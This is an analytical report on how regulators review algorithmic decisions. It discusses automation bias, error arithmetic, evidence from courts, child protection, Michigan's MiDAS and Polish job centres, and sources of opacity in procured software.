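The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) is unusual because it addresses the leaders of regulators rather than of public agencies in general. It complements New Zealand's existing laws and public-service frameworks without adding binding rules. The ministry accepts that AI should not make decisions that affect rights or obligations, but warns that human involvement is not enough. It also expects AI to amplify a regulator's existing strengths and weaknesses. Errors will spread faster and become harder to trace in a regulator with unclear delegations and poor records.

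Much of the ministry's advice is about how leaders behave. They should be able to explain what problem a tool solves before they introduce it, and pause if they can't. They should also consult staff before adopting it, since staff may point out that the problem doesn't need AI. Training should cover the specific tool, its known limitations and what to do when a result looks wrong. The ministry tells leaders to begin with small, reversible trials, to treat stopping a poor one as a success, and to act on concerns without waiting for a formal review. They should also question the software's outputs in front of staff, and ask how an officer reached a decision as well as what she decided.

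Staff should understand roughly how the tool produces its outputs and why these can be wrong. They must be able to defend a decision on grounds other than the software's suggestion, so it would not be enough for an officer to explain a suspension by saying only that the trader scored 86.

The Ministry for Regulation's most useful recommendation is that regulators periodically examine how their reviewers engage with the software, not just how well the software performs. The Ministry gives automation bias as the reason but does not prescribe a method. A regulator could compare how long officers spend on files they approve and files they override, or check whether they opened the supporting documents.

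The guide is weaker on performance targets. The ministry warns that people under time pressure defer to outputs that look authoritative, but it doesn't tell leaders to relax the targets that create the pressure. The guide's two case studies also show that agencies tend to measure use and savings. Department of Conservation staff who advise on applications to operate on public conservation land can use an AI assistant to search long legal and policy documents. About 30 of the 80 to 100 people who could use it do so repeatedly, and some report finding requirements faster. Hutt City Council, which uses AI to summarise and sort documents, assumed that it would save each person about 30 minutes a day and says it has partly achieved this. The council also saved money by not refilling some posts.

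In both organisations, authorised staff remain responsible for statutory decisions. But neither case study gives the number of wrong answers staff caught or describes what happened when someone reported one. Leaving posts empty may also take away the spare time staff need for careful checking.

One advantage for New Zealand's regulators is that few bad habits have had time to form. In the 2025 Public Service Census, 67% of public servants had never tried AI for work and only 12% used it daily or weekly. Because AI use is still so limited, almost nothing is known about whether the ministry's advice works. The ministry published it in May 2026 and offers no comparison between regulators that follow it and those that don't.

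### Training among financial supervisors

Financial supervisors are adopting software quickly. Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, count 197 authorities with at least one supervisory technology tool, compared with 54 in 2022. But only 12% of authorities require the people who build and use AI to take training in ethical principles, according to Resch's *American Banker* opinion article, *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*. The figure comes from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which her employer, the Cambridge SupTech Lab, co-published.

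The same survey found that 37% of authorities had no formal governance or ethical framework for their AI, and that 6% carried out regular ethical audits. Only 8.1% named bias or discrimination as a barrier to using AI. Resch suspects that authorities underreport such risks because they don't look for them. This is plausible, since an authority that never audits its model for bias is less likely to detect it.

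According to S&P Global, the survey covered 148 supervisors, so the 12% that require the training would be about 18 authorities if every supervisor answered the question. The other 88% would include any authority that has excellent voluntary courses or uses no AI. About 67% of authorities were using, piloting or exploring AI, and even if all those with compulsory training were in that group, they would make up only about 18% of it. The survey's other publisher helped write the S&P Global article, so neither account is an independent check on the result.

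A course on ethical principles may also do little to help an officer decide whether a particular alert is wrong. A more relevant finding from the survey, reported by S&P Global, is that 54% of supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. The article is mainly about banks' models, but staff who cannot assess a bank's model will probably struggle to challenge their own agency's.

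These numbers support the claim that supervisors have neglected the conditions for good review. They give less support to leaving the remedy to agencies, because they show that few agencies have acted on their own initiative.

### Two police forces with similar software

If culture matters as much as its advocates believe, two agencies with similar tools should use them differently. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels tested this in 2021 by comparing the police in Berlin and Amsterdam, which both used software to predict where crime was likely. Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises their study.

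Berlin's system, KrimPro, divides the city into 4,500 squares, each 400 metres across, and calculates each square's burglary risk daily. A high-risk square keeps that label for three days. Headquarters sent colour-coded maps to local stations as PDF files. Officers there had no training in the system and found it opaque, but they felt strong pressure to follow its advice, and managers monitored whether they did.

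Amsterdam's Crime Anticipation System also produces a map of risky areas, but most of the force never saw it. Intelligence specialists used it to prepare weekly reports and daily briefings, adding their own knowledge of the area. They could choose which types of crime to display. Managers wanted staff to use the system but did not enforce this, and a minority of the specialists thought it had no value. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels called the Berlin system an "algorithmic cage", because it reinforced existing controls over officers, and the Amsterdam one an "algorithmic colleague", because it supported their professional judgement.

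The researchers interviewed people at different levels of both forces and read policy documents. They deliberately chose forces with comparable technology but different organisations, so the contrast is good evidence that buying a predictive system does not determine how staff will use it. But Université Laval reports no measure of which force made fewer mistakes or prevented more burglaries, so the study cannot show that the colleague model works better than the cage model.

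The difference may also have causes other than culture. A patrol officer with a fixed PDF has less to question than a specialist with an adjustable map. Amsterdam had also made a staffing decision to put trained people between the software and patrol officers. A food regulator could do the same within months by having an experienced officer use its inspection ranking to write the week's plan, instead of sending the ranking to every inspector as a list to complete. That would not necessarily make inspectors feel free to question the plan, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of staffing and culture.

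### Privacy officers and the law on the books

The best-known evidence that practice can advance before legislation does concerns companies. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan accepted that critics were largely right to call American privacy law weak, incomplete and confusing, but argued that nobody had recently studied what companies actually did. They interviewed chief privacy officers at American firms, then extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that they had also spoken to engineers and other staff at the same firms, and to regulators. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger put the total at almost one hundred interviews.

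Privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, two countries with very different laws. According to the publisher's summary of *Privacy on the Ground* (2024), the book based on the research, these countries had more ambiguous regulation and the strongest privacy management. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to set up compliance processes without making privacy part of their ordinary work.

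This is plausibly because a company can never finish complying with a broad duty to treat data fairly, so it needs someone senior enough to argue with the engineers, while a junior employee can complete a detailed checklist. The equivalent for a regulator would be a general duty to make review effective, instead of a rule that an officer must tick six boxes.

The method limits how far the finding generalizes. For the American study, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders in the field. This is a good way to learn about excellent practice, but it cannot show how an ordinary company behaves under a weak law. Interviews with engineers and regulators provided some check on the officers' own accounts. The five countries also differ in many ways besides their privacy laws, and all of them had such laws.

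The research is also older than the current rules. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote *Privacy in Europe*, the EU was still debating the proposal that became the GDPR, which now applies in Germany, France and Spain. Companies and regulators also have different incentives, because a company that mishandles data may lose customers, while a trader who dislikes how a regulator treats her cannot get her licence elsewhere.

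### When culture fails

A person harmed by a decision cannot invoke an agency's culture, so even guidance built around culture needs a statute when someone wants to complain. If a regulator wrongly suspends a stallholder's licence, she can tell a tribunal that no officer read her file, provided a law required someone to read it, but she cannot win by showing that managers discourage overrides. In New Zealand she would rely on section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982. The Ministry for Regulation says this section gives people a right to information about how an agency reached a decision that affects them, and it therefore tells regulators to document the part AI played.

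A good agency culture may spare someone a tribunal appeal over a mistaken decision, because an officer who isn't afraid of looking foolish can admit the mistake by phone. But the person affected has no right to have the mistake handled this way.

Agency culture is easier to measure than critics suggest, since targets, override procedures and fault reports all leave records. But staff respond to whatever auditors count. If a director's bonus depends on a high enough override rate, officers will soon override correct recommendations. Auditors would do better to look at several indicators together and change some of them from year to year.

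New leaders can also undo a good culture faster than a legislature can repeal an Act. A new director can restore the old target of 40 files within a week, and the officers who used to question the software's results will adapt or leave. Australia's aged-care department dropped its promised override before launch, and voluntary guidance would not have stopped it. The worst-run agencies are also the least likely to follow advice.

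Advocates of changing culture first reply that legal duties can also weaken without being repealed. Officials who resent a human review mandate can comply by filling in forms that say a competent officer considered each case, whether or not one did. The closest evidence for this comes from the French and Spanish companies, although having a compliance process doesn't show that they complied in bad faith. The forms are still useful, because the stallholder's lawyer can try to disprove a false statement that an officer read the file, but has no such statement to challenge if the record is missing.

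In *Organizing for Responsible Algorithmization*, Donatz-Fest studied how the Netherlands Police tried to use algorithms responsibly. She found that the force usually responded to a new problem by creating rules, procedures and positions, which could both help and get in the way. Her study is qualitative and covers one organisation, so it cannot show how often either happens. She recommends keeping this bureaucratic response but adding quick practical fixes and longer-term structural change.

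### Using law to protect good habits

A legislature cannot order officers to be brave, but it can make bravery easier. It could forbid agencies to count overrides against the officers who make them, and require agencies to credit the extra time overrides take. It could also require agencies to answer every fault report in writing within 30 days and show the answers to an auditor. These rules would protect officers from some of the consequences of reviewing files properly, without prescribing how to review them.

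The GDPR already contains a rule of this kind. It requires public authorities, other than courts acting as courts, to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management. The authority may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. A regulator could give similar protection to the people who review its automated decisions. This would not guarantee good judgement, and a determined manager could still make a reviewer's work unpleasant, but the reviewer would have clear grounds for complaint.

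Leaders can create some of these conditions without a statute. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, requires an independent evaluation of every AI use before deployment, according to Resch. This gives staff a regular chance to raise doubts about a tool. But the requirement comes from the authority's own ethics framework, so later leaders could drop it.

If a legislature begins with a detailed review procedure, agencies may hire people to complete the forms, who will then have an interest in keeping the forms. If it waits for agencies to improve their habits first, many probably still won't have done so in ten years, judging by the 12% figure. A reasonable compromise would be to enact staff protections and the affected person's right to review immediately, and to settle the detailed procedure after agencies have tried several versions on real files.

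## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Suppose a regulator's software proposes 10,000 licensing decisions a year and gets 500 of them wrong. Officers check every decision and correct 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 200 errors, but they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 285. The regulator finishes the year with 585 errors instead of 500.

Officers who catch 40% of the errors reduce the total only if they wrongly overturn less than about 2.1% of the correct decisions (200 divided by 9,500). More generally, let $e$ be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

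$$c \times e > w \times (1 - e)$$

This condition becomes harder to meet as the software improves. If the software were wrong 20% of the time, the same officers could overturn up to 10% of its correct decisions before they did more harm than good. If it were wrong 1% of the time, the limit would be 0.4%. So when a regulator replaces a crude model with a good one, officers who used to improve the results may start to make them worse.

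For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of all overrides must be right. In the example, only 200 of the 485 overrides (41%) were right. The condition treats all errors as equally serious, which they may not be. Suppose the 500 errors are wrongful suspensions and the 285 new ones are unsafe traders whom officers left in business. A regulator that considers wrongly suspending a trader twice as bad as failing to suspend an unsafe one would still find the review worthwhile.

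Few studies measure both how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce. The evidence below comes from courts, child protection, unemployment offices, university admissions, a military academy and an experiment on hiring and lending, with none from inside a regulator.

### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would correct discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. To represent repaying a loan, each also received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return to the lender.

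The researchers trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both. The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. About a third received advice from the fair models, a third received advice from the generic models and the rest decided alone. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned those with generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

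The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, and they followed fair and generic advice equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Fair advice removed this tendency, while generic advice reversed it and also produced discrimination against Italians.

Yet the professionals often went against the software's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and those who received it earned no more than those who decided alone. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning that people reject automated advice even when it is better than their own judgement. The advice still influenced the professionals enough to pass on the software's prejudices.

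The experiment probably exaggerates some of these problems. The participants had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice if they thought it would predict performance, whereas a real bank that discriminates may face a lawsuit. They also saw only the characteristics that the models used, so unlike a licensing officer, who can usually telephone the applicant, they had no other evidence for correcting a prediction.

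Participants' own preferences for men or women, or for Italians or Germans, affected their choices about equally with and without software. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier work, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2023 article on public-sector decisions, which suggests that people follow advice selectively, when it supports what they already believe. They also cite Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, who reported that front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. An officer who reviews this way will approve a fine for a firm she already distrusts and look for reasons to spare one she likes. Her override rate might look reasonable even if she mostly uses the software's advice as a second reason for decisions she would have made anyway.

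Reviewers may also miss the errors that matter most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If officers corrected fines that were £50 too high but missed those that were £5,000 too high, a count of corrections would make their reviews look much more effective than they were.

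### Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges are experienced decision-makers, but in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study only a tenth of them improved on the algorithm by overriding it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that the study covered 62 judges. The successful group was therefore only about six people.

All the judges had facts that the algorithm lacked, but only those few seem to have used facts that improved their decisions. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which was not a very good predictor of misconduct.

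A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, found no clear benefit or harm in a sample of 1,891. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first field trial of its kind. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they were about as likely as judges who did not see them to be too harsh on people who would not reoffend, or too lenient on people who would. A separate analysis found that the tool alone made more classification errors than the judges did and was unnecessarily harsh in imposing cash bail. Whether overriding a tool does harm therefore depends partly on the tool.

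Some overrides reflect disagreements about values rather than risk. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. If a researcher measures only reoffending, this leniency counts as a mistake, but a judge may believe young people deserve shorter sentences.

Discretion can also introduce prejudice. Kentucky adopted recommended bail conditions tied to a risk score. A study by Albright, described by Lee and colleagues, found that judges were more likely to replace these recommendations with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

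These studies do not suggest that judges routinely accept risk scores without question. In Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time. Researchers cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they assess overrides by comparing lenient and strict judges who were randomly assigned cases, or by estimating risk from similar defendants who went free. Their results depend on how valid those comparisons are.

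Lee and colleagues designed their own experiment, at a selective American university, so that they did not need to know the right decision for each applicant. Two similarly accurate models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score admissions officers saw. Applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

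The statistical uncertainty runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of 1.1 points would matter to them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether officers sensibly ignored small differences between scores or gave the scores little weight at all, in which case they would have been neither rubber-stamping the software nor checking it.

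### A trial in child protection

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection agency in Colorado. Like inspectors, its social workers cannot investigate every case, so they must choose which families to visit. They investigate about 30% of the reports they receive.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial run there from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. For one group of families, teams of about five workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not take the new allegation into account. For the other families, the workers had their usual information but no score.

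The researchers measured harm using hospital records from across the state, which are a better test than the agency's own decisions. Children whose teams could use the score had 21% fewer injury-related admissions, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations and just met the standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, though some were weaker. The researchers found no detectable change in repeat reports or removals from home.

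Workers investigated the same proportion of families as before, but investigations shifted towards children who later proved to be at greater risk of harm. High-scoring children were no more likely than before to receive a visit, so workers were not simply following the scores. The teams' notes suggest that a quick summary of the family's history let workers pay more attention to what had changed at home and what the caller was alleging. The largest gains came in complicated cases.

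The score may also have helped workers correct their own errors. Without the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when they had it. However, the sample contained only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

About 170 workers took part in this trial, so it is more informative about ordinary staff than one of the published analyses of the bail trial, which, as Grimon and Mills point out, evaluated only one judge. But it compared people who had software with people who did not. The question for a human review mandate is whether people improve on software that could decide alone. The researchers could not legally or practically let the score decide, so they simulated it. In their simulations, workers with the score did better than the score alone. This is weaker evidence than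 the trial because it depends on assumptions about visits that never happened.

De-Arteaga and colleagues provide more direct evidence that staff can recognise a bad score. They studied a child-welfare hotline where the tool sometimes displayed an incorrect risk estimate. Lee and colleagues report that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the estimate was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Human review mandates depend on reviewers doing this. Lee and colleagues also cite research from Allegheny County, where workers reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9%, compared with 20% if the algorithm had decided alone.

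### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency is one of the few agencies to have reported separate results for decisions made with and without staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a program called MiDAS to identify suspected fraud and assess penalties. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of a later check on 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed.

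| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final reversal rate for computer-only findings was 85%. The often-quoted rate of 93% comes from an interim review of 22,427 cases, many fewer than the final figure covers. The Associated Press (2017) reported the 93% figure, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeated it in an account of a later $20 million settlement with people the state had falsely accused.

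The error rate was nearly 50% lower in cases that investigators handled, but they may not have caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. If it sent them cases with stronger evidence, the error rate would have been lower even if they had done nothing. The figures also omit everyone an investigator cleared, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty.

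This omission could hide many errors that investigators caught. Suppose their cases were as bad as the computer-only ones, with 85 of every 100 people innocent of fraud. If investigators confirmed all 15 real frauds, a later reversal rate of 44% would mean that they wrongly penalised about 12 people and cleared the other 73, catching about 86% of the false accusations. But the reversal rate would also be 44% if investigators caught no false accusations and only 44 of every 100 people sent to them were innocent. The published figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

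About 9,900 findings that had passed through an investigator were later reversed, and the reasons show a limit of individual review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) analyses the first 14,454 investigator-handled cases to be checked. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over the whole quarter. A roofer who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job, would seem to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when he claimed benefits. An investigator who accepted the agency's method would confirm that he had lied.

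The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. An investigator who questioned it in the roofer's file would have helped only the roofer, while correcting the method itself would have helped thousands of people. This supports the argument for institutional oversight, since the staff and the software applied the same faulty rule.

Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Yet the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) had described all these cases as involving both staff and contact with the claimant. Staff can evidently attempt contact without obtaining the facts, and a mandate that counts letters sent would not show whether they obtained them.

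In most reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings that used averaged wages unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. The reversal rates therefore measure how many fraud findings the agency could not defend, which is a serious failure, but they do not measure the share of people it had paid correctly.

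### Overrides in Polish job centres

Poland's job centres show that reviewers can have authority but rarely use it. In 2014, the government introduced software that used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% went into the third group, which in practice received little help. Clerks could reject the software's classification, but did so in just under 1% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

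Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The override rate comes from "early statistics", and AlgorithmWatch does not say how many cases these covered. If 5% of the classifications were wrong and clerks overrode 1%, they could have corrected only a fifth of the errors, even if every override was right.

However, the override rate probably understates the clerks' influence. During the interview, they had to match people's answers to a list of options, and one question about obstacles to finding work had 22. In some cases, staff adjusted the result to suit the unemployed person, although in many offices the computer effectively decided. A clerk who chooses a different answer to place someone in a different group has influenced the decision without recording an override. This may help the unemployed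 person, but an auditor will see only that the clerk agreed with the software.

Clerks at Poland's local job centres had the formal power to override the profiling system and were well placed to notice its problems. Although 44% of the centres told the government that the profiling was useless in their daily work, the clerks' doubts seem to have had little effect on how they handled individual files. Poland's audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified which data it could use. The government then decided to abolish it.

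### Why the results differ

Access to useful information that the software didn't use seems to explain much of the difference. Child protection workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the score omitted. The more successful judges noticed relevant details in the case file. The hiring and lending professionals saw only what the software had used, so their disagreements with it rested mostly on weighing the same facts differently.

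Reviewers also need to be able to recognise which information matters. Out-of-state addresses misled some experienced judges. The Colorado workers had an advantage because they knew which records the tool used and what it predicted. At the end of the trial, their supervisors could still explain that the score summarised a family's history and did not measure every future risk.

Training and experience may help people judge when to trust advice, though the evidence is thin. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in a target identification exercise. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. They are taught about AI, but they also differ from the public in other ways, and the sample consisted of volunteers. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused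 the difference.

Time affects whether reviewers can use their knowledge. Polish clerks had too little time to consider their cases in detail. Child protection teams also decided within minutes, but the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's past. Software that reduces an officer's reading can leave her time to check its output, but the agency will lose that benefit if it responds by doubling her caseload.

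Polish clerks had more reason to defer to the computer than Colorado workers did. A Polish clerk who overrode it risked having to defend herself, whereas one who accepted a bad result could blame the system. In Colorado, managers encouraged workers to consult the score, but workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring it. The hiring and lending professionals had a financial incentive to be accurate and still rejected good advice, so incentives alone are not enough to make reviewers use good advice.

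More accurate software makes a reviewer's job harder because it leaves her fewer errors to find and makes her less likely to look for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and will probably read it less carefully.

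Studies may disagree partly because of how researchers conduct them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people using AI advice and attributes many contradictory findings to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the software's intended users. A regulator that could test ten of its own inspectors should hesitate to rely on a study of strangers online.

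### What could improve review

An agency can start by giving reviewers fewer files. In the opening example, suppose the regulator can identify 1,000 decisions that contain 300 of the 500 errors, perhaps because the records are incomplete or the businesses are unusual. If the same officers review only these, they correct 120 errors and introduce 21. Total errors fall from 500 to 401, instead of rising to 585. The other 9,000 decisions still contain 200 errors, so the people affected need an easy way to appeal.

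This approach fits the finding that Colorado's gains were largest in complicated cases, but it works only if the agency can predict where the errors are. A model may assign high confidence to a decision even when it has misidentified the trader, so the regulator should also send officers a random sample of apparently simple files.

Officers could also record a judgement before they see the software's output. In Kahn and colleagues' exercise, people identified the target, then received advice and could change their answer. Colorado's teams similarly heard the whole allegation before looking up the score. Neither study compared this order with the reverse, so the benefit is an inference. But an officer who has already written "no serious breach" will at least notice that a score of 91 conflicts with her judgement. The method takes about as long as deciding the case without software, so it is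 more practical for severe penalties or a sample of files than for every renewal.

Making reviewers personally accountable could help or harm, depending on what they must answer for. If they have to justify only their overrides, as Polish clerks feared, they have a reason to approve every automated decision. An agency could instead check samples of both approvals and overrides, and ask the responsible officer to explain errors in either.

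The professionals in the hiring and lending study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends guidelines, training and data for decision-makers on their own performance. The Joint Research Centre did not test whether these measures work.

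Training in Colorado gave workers examples of cases where the score should not determine whether they investigate. State law requires an investigation if someone clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency and a low score. Workers should not open an investigation for a child with a long history and a high score if the new allegation does not legally amount to abuse or neglect. A licensing regulator could prepare similar examples, such as a business whose poor record dates from its previous owner. The trial did not measure the effect of training separately.

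An agency also needs to test its reviewers by adding both files with known errors and files known to be correct to their queue. If officers find 40 of 100 known errors, the agency has a reasonable estimate of how many they catch. The correct files show how often officers wrongly override a correct decision, but that rate is hard to measure because it is low. Among 200 correct files, a 3% rate would produce about six wrongful overrides and a 2% rate about four. The agency would need more than 2,000 correct files to distinguish the two rates reliably, and in the opening example that difference determines whether review helps or harms.

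Checking the overrides themselves would be easier. A panel could take 200 of the 485 overrides in the example and decide each case without knowing what the software or the officer had concluded. If the panel was reliable, it would agree with the officer in about 82 cases, well below half, and the agency would have good evidence that its reviewers were adding errors. The panel would also need to sample the approvals, because about three in every 100 would still be wrong.

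## Whether poor explanations come from too few staff or from how agencies are organised

An officer may be unable to tell a trader why her application failed because the officer did not have time to read the file, or because the file does not record a reason. Hiring more officers would give each of them more time, but it would not ensure that reasons are recorded.

The evidence on this question comes mostly from legal analysis, American and Australian cases about sentencing and housing, and experiments on how people use automated advice, and none of it comes from inside a regulator.

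### What more reviewers can and cannot do

Suppose a regulator reviews $n$ decisions a year, spends $t$ minutes on each, and employs officers who each work $h$ hours a year. The number of officers it needs is

$$S = \frac{n \times t}{60 \times h}$$

Reviewing 200,000 decisions at 15 minutes each takes 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time officers working 1,600 hours a year. If the regulator doubles its staff, officers can spend 30 minutes on each file, enough to open the inspection reports and perhaps phone the trader.

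But suppose the software's vendor keeps one factor in the score secret, such as how often a trader has changed her bank. That factor isn't in the file, so an officer with 30 minutes is no more likely to find it than one with 15, and all 62 officers would send out letters that omit it.

Explanations also take time to read. If the software adds a page of explanation to each file, and the page takes three minutes to read, the regulator needs another 10,000 hours a year, or about six more officers. Without them, reading the page takes up a fifth of the time for each review.

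### Sources of opacity and their remedies

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a blog post about her article, calls them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. Intentional opacity is secrecy. Illiterate opacity means the information is available but people lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Intrinsic opacity comes from the model itself, which may combine so much data that even its developers cannot follow how it reached a result.

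The post suggests a remedy for each kind of opacity. Legislatures can repeal secrecy laws or appoint auditors to examine systems on the public's behalf, much as they do for medicines. Education can reduce illiterate opacity. Intrinsic opacity is the hardest to deal with because the only real remedy is to design the system differently.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) adds "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who build or run a system don't think to record what they did. The table applies all four kinds of opacity to a licensing regulator.

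| Source of opacity | Example | Main remedy | What more staff would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The vendor won't list the factors behind a score | Contract terms and disclosure rules | Little, unless the contract lets them test the software |
| Lack of technical knowledge | The regulator has the model's documentation, but nobody there can interpret it | Specialist staff and training | A great deal, if they have the right skills |
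| Nature of the model | Thousands of inputs interact, so nobody can give a simple reason for a score | A simpler model, or limits on how officers use the complex one | Specialists who can compare models |
| Missing records | Nobody noted why traders are suspended at a score of 80 | Record-keeping rules | Someone to keep the records and check them |

### What the vendor keeps secret

Vendors keep their models secret to protect them from competitors, and agencies do so to stop people gaming them. Cobbe and colleagues report that an applicant in Australia could not find out how an automated system calculated rent subsidies, because it was a third party's protected intellectual property. More housing officers would not have changed that. American freedom of information law exempts trade secrets. Cohen and colleagues say this exemption also shelters technical information about the tools that agencies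 buy from vendors, and they would narrow it.

A regulator can best deal with secrecy before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. It could insist on the right to see every factor and its weight, test the software with invented files, explain results to the people affected and give the details to a court. A small council may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but 50 councils buying together might have enough. Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann looked to government contracts as a way to improve accountability in a 2021 article, which Jotwell reviewed.

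Skilled staff could uncover some secrets if they had a right to test the software. An analyst could submit details for two invented traders who differ only in their postcode. If one scores 86 and the other 71, the postcode affects the result. But she won't discover a factor that she never thinks to vary, or data that the vendor adds from another source.

Whether disclosing a factor leads to gaming depends on the factor. If restaurants repair their fridges because they learn that the model counts broken ones, the regulator has got what it wanted. But they may steer unhappy customers elsewhere if they learn that it counts complaints made through the council's website. The regulator could publish the fridge factor and reveal the complaints factor only to an appeal tribunal.

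Agencies sometimes can't explain a decision even though nobody is deliberately hiding anything. *The right to an explanation nobody can give* (Murphy, 2026) describes British public-sector systems whose results pass through so many vendors, subcontractors and platform providers that no party can trace the whole route. Murphy runs a company that sells more traceable platforms, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, and he doesn't say how many systems have it.

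### Buying software as a policy decision

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that an agency can make policy by buying a predictive model, even if its officials think they are only buying equipment. Someone has to decide what the model should predict, which past cases it should learn from and which mistakes matter most. An agency that leaves these choices to the vendor has handed over part of its job.

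Choosing a cut-off score means choosing between missing unsafe traders and investigating safe ones. Suppose a regulator licenses 1,000 traders, 50 of whom are unsafe. With a cut-off of 80, the software flags 30 unsafe traders and 20 safe ones. Lowering the cut-off to 70 flags 45 unsafe traders and 150 safe ones, so the regulator finds 15 more unsafe traders but investigates 130 more safe ones. A statistician can calculate these figures, but the right cut-off depends on how much trouble safe businesses should have to accept to protect the public. The software vendor may make that decision by setting a default cut-off.

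In Wisconsin, nobody could establish how the COMPAS risk scores used in sentencing took account of gender, which state law bars judges from using as a sentencing factor. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case in 2017, the Solicitor General conceded that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the Court not to take the case, partly because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Wisconsin said that COMPAS compared each offender with others of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that state officials had ever discussed how to treat gender, and concluded that they had left it to the vendor. Giving judges more time for each case would not have shown them how the scores used gender.

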